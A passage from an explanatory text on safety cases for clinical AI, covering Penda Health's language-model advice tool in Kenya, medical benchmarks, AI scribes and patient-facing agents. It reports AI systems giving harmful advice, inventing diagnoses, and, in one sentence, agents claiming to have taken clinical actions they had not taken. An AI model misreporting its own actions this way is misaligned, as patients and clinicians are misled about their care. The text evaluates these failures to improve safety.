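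### What can be complete

A team cannot list every failure mode of learned clinical software, and could not prove the list was complete even if it did. The team can easily complete a search in the narrow sense of applying every guide word to every step and recording the result, but this shows only that it followed its method.

An argument can be complete in a more useful sense if it leaves no part of the risk unaddressed, including the part from failures nobody has listed. For the learned penicillin alert, the claim that the team has identified every credible failure mode would give way to four claims that evidence can support or refute:

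1. The team searched by a stated method, and people with no stake in the product tried to refute both the hazard list and the evidence.
2. In a stated number of reviewed cases, harm from any cause stayed below a stated limit, for patients like those in the review.
3. If the alert fails in an unforeseen way, the pharmacists' checks will catch most of the dangerous orders, even when the alert has given no warning.
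4. Named people will notice a change in performance within a stated time, and can switch the alert off without leaving patients worse protected than before.

These claims overlap deliberately, so that one may cover another's weakness. For example, the limit in the second claim fails if the patients change, and the fourth claim covers detecting that change. All four can still be true when an unlisted failure harms someone. The safety case would then have been complete but wrong about that patient, and the hospital would have to decide whether the claims still hold.

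Epic's first sepsis model would have failed this test even if nobody had foreseen a pandemic. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had tested it at scale, and its published accuracy did not show whether the alert came before clinicians suspected sepsis. A hospital could have checked this by running the model for a few months without showing clinicians its alerts, and counting only the scores from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

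## Language-model advice in African primary care clinics

A hospital can test a sepsis alert by running it silently and counting its mistakes, because the alert either appears or doesn't. A language-model assistant is harder to test because it writes free text about any condition a patient might have. Testers have to judge each answer separately and notice what it left out. Some of the most detailed attempts to do this come from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya.

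Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has trained for three years and completed a supervised one-year internship. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in OECD countries, so clinical officers often have no senior colleague to ask.

### From decision trees to AI Consult

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda began by building decision trees for some common conditions into its record system in 2019 and 2020. Together with other quality work, these raised adherence to guidelines from the national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year. The trees did little for the many conditions they didn't cover.

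In February 2024 Penda added AI Consult. In all the Penda studies described here, it sent the visit notes, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first version, the clinician pressed a button to get written feedback. The second version, from January 2025, checks the notes automatically each time the clinician leaves an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications. It shows a green tick for no concerns, a yellow bell that the clinician may open, or a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge. Penda added the green tick after noticing that clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear.

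Penda's quality team audited 100 answers from the first version. They could rate 99 of them, on a scale from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding), and scored none below 3. By the rough rule used in earlier sections, that result is compatible with harmful answers in up to 3% of cases (3/99). A larger review then found harmful answers at more than twice that rate.

### What reviewers found in 1,469 consultations

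For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) sampled visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had asked the first version of the tool for its fullest feedback. Penda recruited 30 Kenyan physicians as reviewers, who had half a day of training and passed a calibration exercise. At least one reviewer read the clinician's first notes, the tool's answer and the final notes for each visit. Reviewers counted an answer as potentially harmful if, for example, it contained a wrong diagnosis, an unsuitable drug or dose, or an inappropriate test, or left out a critical alternative diagnosis. They attributed a change in the notes to the tool only if the change matched something specific in the tool's answer and departed from the first notes.

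Reviewers judged that 99% of the answers fitted local guidelines. They found invented or inaccurate content in 50 answers (3.4%), such as "FGC" expanded to "female genital circumcision" when the clinician had meant "fair general condition". They considered 115 answers (7.8%) potentially harmful, 37 of them seriously. Penda's earlier audit found no harmful answers among 99, a result that would have had about a 1 in 3,000 chance if the true rate had been 7.8%. The two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards, although the audited answers may also have been of a different kind.

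The clinicians' own notes were much worse. Reviewers had a safety concern about 547 of the first notes (37%), and in 137 visits the possible harm was severe or life-threatening. Yet clinicians made no changes in response to the tool in 917 visits (62%).

The study's abstract says that the tool led clinicians to "fully" remove a risk in 118 visits, or 8.0%. According to the detailed results, they removed it fully in 67 and partly in 51. The table compares this with what happened to harmful advice:

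| Taken up by the clinician | Harmful advice | Helpful advice about a risk in the first notes |
|---|---|---|
| Fully | 25 | 67 |
| Partly | 42 | 51 |
| Not at all | 48 | 362 |
| Total | 115 | 480 |
| Share taken up | 58% | 25% |

Agweyu and colleagues put the share of helpful advice that clinicians took up at 22%. They appear to have divided 118 by all 547 notes with a safety concern, including those where the tool gave no helpful advice about the concern. Another question in the same review implies that 666 notes had a risk, which would make the share 18%. On any of these counts, clinicians took up harmful advice at more than twice the rate of helpful advice, but they took up more helpful advice in total because there was much more of it.

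At least part of the difference can be explained without assuming that clinicians are drawn to bad advice. When the researchers re-examined the answers rated as major concerns, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician follows that kind of advice by changing nothing, whereas following helpful advice about a risk means changing a plan, perhaps after explaining the change to the patient. This explanation is only slightly reassuring, because a tool that endorses an existing mistake may leave the clinician with no reason to recheck it.

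Harmful advice appeared at least partly in the final notes of 67 of the 1,469 visits (4.6%). Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and found no resulting injury. The ratings were partly subjective, since one reviewer raised 10 of the 37 serious concerns.

### Fewer errors, with coaching

For the second version, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool, while for the other half it ran silently. Korom and colleagues count 39,849 visits between January and April 2025, though their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits. In the main study period, from March, they found fewer errors in visits with the tool:

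| Type of error | Relative reduction, first month | Relative reduction, main period |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% | 32% |
| Tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The reductions for diagnosis and treatment in the first month were small enough to be due to chance. Clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same as clinicians who could not see the alerts. Penda then started what it calls active deployment. Colleagues at each clinic coached the others, and Penda sent clinicians their own rate of unresolved red alerts and their ranking among their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. The coaching may not explain the whole drop, because Penda had also made the tool faster and more reliable during the first month.

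A safety case that cites the 13% therefore has to include the coaching in its operating context. A clinic that buys the same software but does not provide the coaching should expect something closer to 4%. The ranking also adds a hazard, because clinicians can improve their position by deferring to a red alert that is wrong.

The panel judged the notes rather than the patients. The tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, and their notes ran to about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 without it, so some of the apparent improvement, especially in history-taking, may consist of clinicians writing down what they already did. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a different study design at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from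 a language model. Physicians at the clinic then examined and treated the same patients, and compared the two plans without knowing which was which. Health workers liked the advice and changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients, but neither finding shows that the changes were improvements.

Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of Penda patients treated with the tool's help reported not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 38% of patients answered. How patients feel about a visit is also a doubtful measure of safety. Those who received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), possibly because they were pleased to get the medicine.

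Penda staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician did not have the tool, though the silent version had produced several red alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen, in the group with the tool. The tool had recommended oxygen, but this was early in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Korom and colleagues conclude that the tool's advice did not actively cause harm in any of the 12 cases. That test is too lenient for a hazard log because it leaves out harm the tool failed to prevent. An alert that fails to appear is the first failure mode in the penicillin example. Three other reports from the group with the tool describe it failing to suggest a safer alternative, including one in which a patient in early pregnancy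 got a drug she should not have had.

OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and writing, and selected the physicians on the panel. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda. The raters did not know who had the tool, so they could hardly have favoured it deliberately, but the two companies chose what to measure. Their involvement makes the later trial, sponsored by the health organisation PATH, more valuable, although three of its authors were from Penda.

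### The randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the second version. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and telephoned them after 3 and 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which covers returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency or more specialised care, and adverse events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six family physicians judged the cases without knowing which group each patient was in.

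Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were instead lower with the tool, at 0.77 times the odds without it (uncertainty range 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment matters because the groups had different mixes of clinics. At the largest clinic, for example, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. The adjusted result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool to one more.

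The trial could reliably detect only a reduction of half or more in treatment failure, so it makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a small one. Reviewers of 2,000 visits rated diagnoses and treatment plans higher when clinicians had the tool, but antibiotic prescribing for fever did not change. Consultations took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, whereas in the earlier study clinicians with the tool took about three minutes longer.

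Alastair Denniston, who chaired Britain's National Commission and is an author of the trial, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that AI "can be integrated safely into real clinical workflows". The trial paper also calls the assistance safe, but warns that finding no difference is not evidence of equal safety. Independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events to the tool. By the rule of three, a rough guide, finding no such harm in 4,693 patients is compatible with a rate as high as one in about 1,600, or about 250 patients a year at Penda's 400,000 annual visits. Reviewers are also unlikely to blame the tool for an injury that it only failed to prevent.

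The trial included a separate check of 1,000 red alerts. Physicians rated 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians thought the clinician's decision was justified in only 284 of the 1,000. Since most alerts were sound, in most of the unjustified decisions the clinician probably didn't fully follow good advice.

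### What the tool leaves out

Checking red alerts cannot show how often the tool should have raised one and didn't. The earlier study provides some evidence, because its physicians rated visits without seeing the tool's final colour for each category:

| Final colour | Visits with an error in tests | In diagnosis | In treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 29% | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 33% | 35% | 54% |
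| Green | 31% | 21% | 34% |

The colours are informative about diagnosis and treatment but not about tests. Even when treatment received a green tick, a physician found a treatment error in a third of visits. Some of these apparent misses are differences of opinion, because two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about errors. A clinician who takes the tick as a second opinion would still often be wrong.

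Case-based tests can measure omissions more directly, because experts decide beforehand what a good answer must include. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built such a test from 100 cases based on questions that American primary care doctors had sent to specialists. They have since extended it to models from 2026. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme score.

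The benchmark's main score combines precision, the share of recommended actions that are appropriate, with recall, the share of necessary actions that the answer includes. In its simplest form, without the extra weight for serious errors, the score is:

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a patient needs eight things and the assistant recommends four of them and nothing else, its precision is 100%, its recall is 50% and its F1 score is 67%. A doctor who checks each of the four recommendations will find no mistake, as in the antibiotic example, where the software could not read the scanned letter.

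Across the main systems that Wu and colleagues tested, following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than no action. Performance also fell when the researchers changed details that should not have affected the advice.

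Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 American physicians wrote plans for some of the cases with and without a language model. Their plans were better with it, but they left out many of its good suggestions, which suggests that reluctance to take advice is not limited to Nairobi. If they had added all the model's suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the model as they used it.

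A model's average score can hide its failures on particular kinds of question. *IatroBench* (2026), another benchmark, rates the harm from omissions on a scale of 0 (none) to 4. In one scenario about harm reduction, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five attempts, while four of the five other models scored 0.2 or less. In several scenarios of another type, GPT-5.2 scored 0.

Penda can replace the model inside AI Consult without changing the rest of the tool, but the trial's results apply only to the model it used. Tests of this kind are therefore useful to Penda, since a fixed set of cases would show within a day whether a new model omits more than the old one. However, these cases reflect specialist practice in American teaching hospitals, so Penda would need its own. The scoring is also strict, because an action that the answer implies but doesn't state often counts as missing. Wu and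 colleagues used eight language models to generate the list of possible actions, so the list may lack an important action that none of the eight proposed, and no system would lose marks for omitting it.

### A fragment of a safety case

Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its scope. The following fragment is an illustration built from the published results, and neither Penda nor the researchers wrote it. The top claim is that the second version of AI Consult, with GPT-4o, is acceptably safe for clinical officers to use at Penda's clinics, with the coaching in place. Four claims support it:

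| Claim | Evidence for it | Strongest defeater | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output quality: the advice is rarely harmful and rarely omits something important | 92% of red alerts were safe and appropriate | Physicians found treatment errors in 34% of visits with a green tick for treatment | Partly supported |
| Detection: clinicians reject most harmful advice and follow most good advice | They rejected 48 of 115 harmful answers from the first version | They took up the other 67, and physicians thought 716 of 1,000 responses to red alerts unjustified | Defeated |
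| Net effect: patients are better off with the tool than without it | Fewer errors in the notes in one study, better-rated plans in the trial | The trial found no clear reduction in treatment failure | Partly supported |
| Fit to the setting: the advice suits local guidelines, drugs and tests | Kenyan physicians judged that 99% of answers fitted local guidelines | Some clinicians reported problems with advice on meningitis and heart attacks | Supported for common conditions at Penda |

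Some of the evidence about detection and fit to the setting comes from the first version of the tool. A reviewer could reasonably object, because the second version has a different prompt and interrupts the clinician. The claim about fit to the setting would also be unsupported if another organisation installed the tool in, for example, a rural public clinic with fewer drugs and no laboratory.

The defeated claim matters most because a human check is usually the main control in decision support. The intensive-care doctors in the earlier simulation stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations, but those were extreme doses in a study about AI. At Penda, clinicians rejected 42% on ordinary working days. The sample is small, with an uncertainty range of 33% to 51%, but even a 51% rejection rate would be a poor basis for a safety argument.

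Following harmful advice is worse than ignoring good advice, because the former may cause a new injury while the latter mostly leaves the patient where they would have been without the tool. Penda could therefore drop the part of the claim about clinicians detecting harmful advice and argue instead that the tool seldom gives it. Adding fixed checks for drug doses and for drugs that are dangerous in pregnancy, for example, would support that argument. Alternatively, Penda could train clinicians to recognise bad advice and test them with deliberate errors. Coaching them to clear red alerts does not help them recognise bad advice and may make them worse at it.

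### Why a net benefit is not enough, and when it may be

A team might be tempted to skip these repairs and rely on the third claim, reasoning that a tool which prevents more harm than it causes must be safe enough. The following figures are invented. Suppose clinics have 10,000 visits a year, 300 of them by pregnant women, and the tool prevents 60 injuries and causes 20:

| Patients injured | Without the tool | With the tool | With the tool switched off in pregnancy |
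|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant women | 9 | 22 | 9 |
| Everyone else | 291 | 238 | 238 |
| Total | 300 | 260 | 247 |

The tool reduces the total by 40 but more than doubles the injuries among pregnant women. A team that compared only the totals in a trial would count this as a success. They would have no reason to look for the simple restriction in the last column, which protects the pregnant women and also improves the total.

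A tool can have a net benefit even if it leaves a hazard uncontrolled, because large gains in other areas can outweigh the harm. The test that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable does not allow this offsetting, because it applies to each further safety measure separately. Penda's tool has misread an abbreviation and treated an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal at Nairobi's altitude. Penda can add a line to the prompt for each such error with almost no effort, and it ought to do so however many errors the tool prevents elsewhere.

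Still, a safety case should give some weight to the comparison with unaided care. Withholding the tool is not safe when reviewers have safety concerns about 37% of clinicians' first notes and no physician is available to read them. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026) found that models outscored local clinicians in Rwanda on every measure, even when answering in Kinyarwanda. Wu and colleagues put the question as "compared with what?", and a regulator who refuses every tool with an uncontrolled hazard is choosing the hazards of unaided care for patients.

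The argument is open to abuse, because almost anything looks acceptable next to bad enough care. A supplier could use it to sell poor clinics a product that no hospital in London would accept. One protection is to compare the tool with the best alternative the clinic could afford. Penda's decision trees, together with its other quality work, more than doubled adherence to guidelines without any language model. A clinic with neither these measures nor a language model should probably compare the two before assuming that its choice is between AI and nothing. The language model would be hard to beat on running costs, which were about four US cents per patient in the trial.

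The tool must also have a real benefit, and the evidence for one is weaker than the enthusiasm suggests. Studies at Penda show better notes and plans, no clear effect on patients' health, and no sign of serious harm in a trial too small to rule it out. That seems enough to justify continued use there, provided Penda fixes the hazards it can easily fix and reviews a random sample of visits with green ticks as well as those with red alerts. It is not enough to justify use in a clinic without Penda's coaching and quality team, where the tool might give the same harmful advice with much less benefit.

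## AI scribes, record summaries and automated patient conversations

In 2025 a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London was invited to a diabetic eye screening, although he did not have diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reports that the invitation probably resulted from a summary in his medical record marked "generated by Annie AI". Annie, made by the company Anima Health, drafts summaries of the documents that GP practices receive. The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary left this out and described chest pain, likely angina and Type 2 diabetes. It also listed drugs and doses he had never taken and named the source as "Health Hospital" in "Health City".

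Clinicians and booking systems treat what is in the record as fact, so Annie could affect care even though, unlike Penda's AI Consult, it did not advise anyone on treatment. A doctor who reads "Type 2 diabetes" may order tests or change a prescription, and has little reason to doubt the diagnosis. A false entry can therefore affect decisions for years, including decisions by people who have never seen the software.

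As a control, a medical summariser at the practice (a member of staff who prepares record entries) checked each draft before filing it. According to Matthew Noble, who spoke for the NHS, the summariser noticed the mistake and started correcting it, but was distracted and saved the original version.

| Step | What happened | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Annie produced false diagnoses | None reported | The false draft reached the summariser |
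| Checking | The summariser spotted the mistake | Human review | Worked |
| Filing | The summariser saved the wrong version | None reported | The false diagnoses entered the record |
| Use | The patient received a screening invitation | None reported | The error affected his care |
| Discovery | A nurse questioned the diagnosis | A blood test that happened to be the next day | Worked, by luck |

Noble called this a one-off human error. In a hazard log, that error explains why the control failed, but the false draft is a separate cause and needs its own controls. More training in spotting errors would not have helped, because the summariser did spot this one. The software could have blocked the original draft from being filed once somebody had started editing it, and could have checked the hospital's name against a list of real hospitals. We cannot tell whether the case was a one-off without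 knowing how many false drafts Annie produces and how many of them staff correct.

### Counting errors in generated notes

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) measured how often such drafts are wrong. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, each on 25 transcripts of mock GP consultations, producing 450 notes. They recruited 50 doctors and had two check each note against its transcript, sentence by sentence. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

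A sentence in the note with no basis in the transcript counted as a hallucination. A clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that was missing from the note counted as an omission. The doctors graded an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

| Error | All errors | Rate | Major errors | Major errors per 100 notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 191 | 1.47% of 12,999 note sentences | 84 | 19 |
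| Omission | 1,712 | 3.45% of 49,590 transcript sentences | 286 | 64 |

The percentages make the notes look safer than they were, because clinicians act on whole notes and there were about four major errors for every five notes. The omission rate is also low partly because it is calculated over every sentence in the conversation, including greetings and small talk that no note should contain.

Changing the prompt had large effects, and not always the intended ones:

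| Experiment | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| 5: model extracts the facts first, then writes the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| 8: new template and more detailed style rules | 1 | 10 | 74 |

Extracting the facts first produced six times as many major hallucinations as the structured prompt, although it seems like a safety measure. A supplier therefore has to repeat its tests whenever it edits its prompt, even if the edit looks like an obvious improvement. The fall from four major hallucinations to one in experiment 8 could easily be due to chance. The fall in omissions is more convincing, but ten major omissions in 25 notes is still a lot.

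Asgari and colleagues say they reduced major errors below previously reported rates for human notes. But the human figures they cite, at least one error and four omissions per note, include errors of every severity. The 25 notes in experiment 8 had 84 omissions of any severity, or 3.4 per note, which is only slightly better than the human figure.

The transcript total is exactly 18 × 2,755, so every experiment almost certainly used the same 25 consultations. The team therefore adjusted its prompts and measured the results on the same conversations, whereas AMLAS requires separate data for verification. Asgari and colleagues work at Tortus AI, a London company, and were testing their own note-writing pipeline. To their credit, they published the experiment that went badly, but other people still need to test the final prompt on new patients.

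Such tests are rare. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies, of which only two tested a model on outside data and one analysed the risk to patients. Reported hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%, and the figure from Asgari and colleagues is at the bottom of that range. In the earlier study *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, reviewers rated generated notes 4.06 out of 5 for patient safety and physicians' notes 4.50.

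Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* reports that around 40% of UK GPs use AI scribes. Evidence from everyday use consists mainly of reported mistakes. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a warning from Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog. One scribe dropped the word "null" from a test result of "null demyelination", and the patient was told they had nerve damage. Another replaced a drug with one that had a similar name. A third left out an instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication, and a fourth recorded advice to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

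These cases cannot give an error rate, because nobody counted the correct notes or the mistakes that patients missed. They show that clinicians in real consultations have missed the kinds of errors that Asgari and colleagues found in mock ones. Reversed meanings, as with "null", made up 30% of the hallucinations in their study.

### Aftab's safety case for conversational agents

Conversational agents talk to patients directly, for example to ask about symptoms after an operation. No clinician reviews the agent's questions before the patient hears them, so the safety case has to cover the conversation as well as any note that follows. Aftab's (2025) doctoral thesis at the University of York, *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, develops a method for building such a safety case.

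Aftab starts with a taxonomy, a hierarchy of the ways an agent can fail. Its top level has four categories: software, hardware, user and environment. The software category follows the parts of a traditional agent, which turn speech into text, work out what the patient means, choose an action and word the reply. These are some of the failure modes:

| Part | Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Word substitution | "Benazepril" becomes "Benadryl" |
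| Understanding | Wrong intent | A woman says her husband is losing consciousness, and the agent asks for his name |
| Choice of action | Overlooked context | The agent suggests a decongestant that may interact with a drug the patient has already mentioned |
| Human reviewer | Human error | A supervisor under time pressure enters the wrong data |

The taxonomy makes guide words more specific. When a SHARD team asks what happens if the understanding part produces an incorrect value, the team can use the taxonomy to find the failure mode "wrong intent" and likely causes, such as too few training examples of rare but serious complaints.

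After rating the hazards, the team derives requirements at three levels. Aftab gives these examples:

- **System:** the agent confirms its understanding of a critical symptom with the patient before continuing.
- **Model:** the model recognises at least 90% of critical statements.
- **Data:** the training data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate.

These requirements can depend on one another. Suppose that 1,000 patients report sudden loss of vision and the model recognises 900 of the reports. If the agent asks for confirmation only when it detects a critical symptom, it will not ask any of the other 100 patients. To protect them, it would have to read back every answer, including those that seem harmless.

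Aftab's other safeguard is to measure the model's uncertainty. The method runs the model several times on the same sentence with random parts of it switched off, and averages the probabilities it gives to each possible meaning. It then calculates their entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

If the model splits its probability evenly between two possible meanings, the entropy is 1, and a split of 99% to 1% gives about 0.08. When the entropy is high, the agent can ask again or pass the patient to a human. This helps with unfamiliar sentences, but not when the model is confident and wrong, which Aftab lists as a separate fault.

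The safety case is an argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) with one branch per hazard. For an agent that advises on insulin in pregnancy, one branch covers an incorrect dose and another covers a failure to give any dose. The main case study is Hinata, an agent that NHS hospitals use to handle calls about cataract symptoms. Its argument runs from a hazard down to the model and the training data. Separate confidence arguments give reviewers reasons to trust particular steps and items of evidence, such as the data on cataract symptoms.

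Aftab interviewed technical and clinical stakeholders to evaluate the method, and they broadly agreed that the hazards were realistic. Aftab concludes that the method helps teams find failures that depend on context and trace requirements back to hazards. Interviews are better at confirming listed hazards than at revealing missing ones. Aftab also rates risks before controls are applied and does not cover the formal acceptance of residual risk, which a hospital would still have to decide under DCB0160.

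### Testing agents with simulated patients

*MATRIX* (Lim, He and colleagues, 2025) turned a hazard analysis into an automated test. Eight of the 12 authors work at Ufonia, which makes Dora, an agent that talks to NHS patients, and three of the others had worked on the sepsis analyses described earlier. The team listed 17 kinds of patient input, such as an emergency or casual chat, and 28 ways the agent should behave. It then applied SHARD to each expected behaviour, which gave 40 hazardous scenarios. Analysing behaviours instead of the agent's internal parts suits language models because they have no separate parts for understanding and deciding.

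One language model plays the patient, and another reads the finished conversation and judges whether a hazard occurred. The team tested candidate judges on 80 safe conversations and 160 in which a language model had inserted hazardous behaviour on request. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 99.9% of the hazardous conversations, compared with 95% for clinicians, and both wrongly flagged about 16% of the safe ones. Errors that a model inserts on request may be easier to spot than those an agent makes by itself, so the 99.9% could be too high.

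Lim and colleagues then tested five models on 14 of the 40 scenarios, running each scenario three times in each of ten clinical areas, for a total of 2,100 conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, passing 69%, and the smallest model passed 20%. Across all five, the agents passed only 18% of emergencies related to the condition they were asking about and 33% of other emergencies.

The judge's false alarms lower all of these scores. If it flags 16% of safe conversations and misses almost no hazards, a measured pass rate of 69% corresponds to a true rate of about 82% (0.69/0.84). The same correction raises the 18% pass rate to only about 21%, so the finding about emergencies still holds. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged its own conversations, so its first place would have been more convincing with a different judge.

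These models are now old. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which used a different test, found that the best agents passed on clinical safety in 97–99% of conversations and the weakest in 56%. Some agents still invented pharmacy details or claimed to have taken clinical actions they had not taken. A patient who wrongly believes an agent has ordered a prescription may wait days for it.

Even a small failure rate can affect many patients when a system is widely used. Ufonia reported more than 165,000 patient interactions by April 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Shipping AI to a Million Patients Without an A/B Test* (2026). If 1% of those conversations failed, 1,650 patients could be affected. The failure rate of Ufonia's system, Dora, may be quite different because it combines language models with fixed controls.

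### What a taxonomy can do for free text

Nobody can list all the sentences a language model might write, so testers have to sort them into kinds. A good taxonomy covers cases that nobody has seen. For example, the drug swap that Healthwatch reported fits Aftab's word-substitution class. A team with that class in its hazard log could have required the scribe to check each drug name against the patient's prescriptions, which works even for pairs of names nobody thought of. The general safety rules for chemotherapy also covered cases that nobody had foreseen.

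The Annie case shows the limits of Aftab's taxonomy, which includes the reviewer's mistake under human error but has no obvious place for the invented hospital. The thesis mainly concerns agents built from separate parts, and its classes came from that design. An agent of that kind that fills in reply templates has little opportunity to make up a diagnosis, and a new design introduced this kind of failure.

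Aftab says that a taxonomy should be comprehensive, leaving out no *known* object of interest. Teams can meet that standard and still miss unknown failures. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) derives its taxonomy for general clinics, which has six domains and 21 risks, from five patient-safety frameworks and a structured expert vote. The experts agreed on the list, but they may all have overlooked the same risk. Because the taxonomy supplies both the training scenarios and the tests, a high score may mean only that the model has learned to handle the listed risks.

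Very broad classes can make a taxonomy complete. For example, any difference in content between a note and the conversation must be an addition, an omission or a change. Those three classes cover every such difference, but they are too broad to help a tester decide which differences to look for. A specific class, such as "the scribe drops a word that reverses a test result", does help, but there is no logical guarantee that a list of such classes is complete.

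Even the broad classes cover only whether a note matches what people said. Eastern Eye reports a University of Edinburgh study which found that patients may be less willing to disclose sensitive matters, such as past substance abuse, if they know AI is processing the consultation. An accurate note of that conversation could therefore lack a fact that makes a prescription dangerous.

Automated judges can hide gaps in a hazard taxonomy. *When Patients Cut In* (2026) extends this kind of testing to patients who interrupt, which MATRIX could not cover because it used text. Under one of the paper's prompts, the judge can pass a conversation only if none of the listed hazards occurred. The judge should err on the side of finding a hazard, but an agent that fails in an unlisted way can still pass. Clinicians should also read a random sample of the passed conversations without seeing the list and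 record any concerns. If many of these concerns fit no existing class, the taxonomy is not ready to support a safety claim.

### NHS rules for scribes

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* applies the ordinary NHS safety process to scribes. HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025) covered the first version in April 2025. The second version requires or recommends the following:

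- The organisation completes DCB0160 and plans how it will monitor the product.
- The supplier completes DCB0129 and, to join the national registry, registers the product with the MHRA as at least a Class I device.
- Users review and approve every output before anyone acts on it, and the organisation trains them to do so.
- The organisation audits notes and collects its own monitoring data, independently of the manufacturer.
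- Pilots last no more than four months and do not exempt a supplier from the rules.

The guidance describes several hazards specific to scribes. Scribes may work less well for people with some accents or with speech disorders. Users can also type instructions that take the product beyond its intended purpose, such as a request to suggest a diagnosis.

Outside checks are weaker than the list suggests. Suppliers certify themselves for the registry, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete. The Next Web reports that the MHRA has not classified scribes as medical devices. Under the MHRA's recent guidance, software that only transcribes is not a device, but software that suggests a diagnosis or treatment may be. Summarising with generative AI probably makes a product a device, according to NHS England's guidance. Registration as a device would not ensure safety, since Annie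 was already a Class I device when it produced the false diagnoses.

Organisations also have few examples to work from when they write their safety cases. The second version listed templates for hazard logs and safety cases as due in early 2026. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* later included example hazard logs in the material still to come in 2026 and 2027.

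### Does review catch the errors?

Most of the burden of catching errors therefore falls on the clinician who approves the note. A safety case can easily show that someone clicked "approve" on every note, but it also needs evidence that the review removes most major errors.

The doctors in Asgari and colleagues' study had a transcript, a second reviewer and instructions to check every sentence. A GP has a memory of the consultation and another patient waiting. Hallucinations are easier to notice because they are on the screen, whereas to notice an omission the GP has to remember what the patient said. Experiment 8 produced the equivalent of 4 major hallucinations and 40 major omissions per 100 notes. The table combines those figures with invented catch rates:

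| Hallucinations caught | Omissions caught | Major errors left per 100 notes |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 44 |
| 90% | 90% | 4 |
| 90% | 50% | 20 |
| 99% | 50% | 20 |
| 90% | 75% | 10 |

If reviewers miss half of the omissions, catching more hallucinations makes almost no difference. Advice to "check the note for mistakes" doesn't help reviewers find omissions, because it directs their attention to what the note contains. It would probably help more to ask clinicians to name any new drug, any urgent warning and the follow-up plan before they see the draft, so that the software could compare their answers with the note. This would take perhaps 20 seconds per patient, which would use up some of the time the scribe saves.

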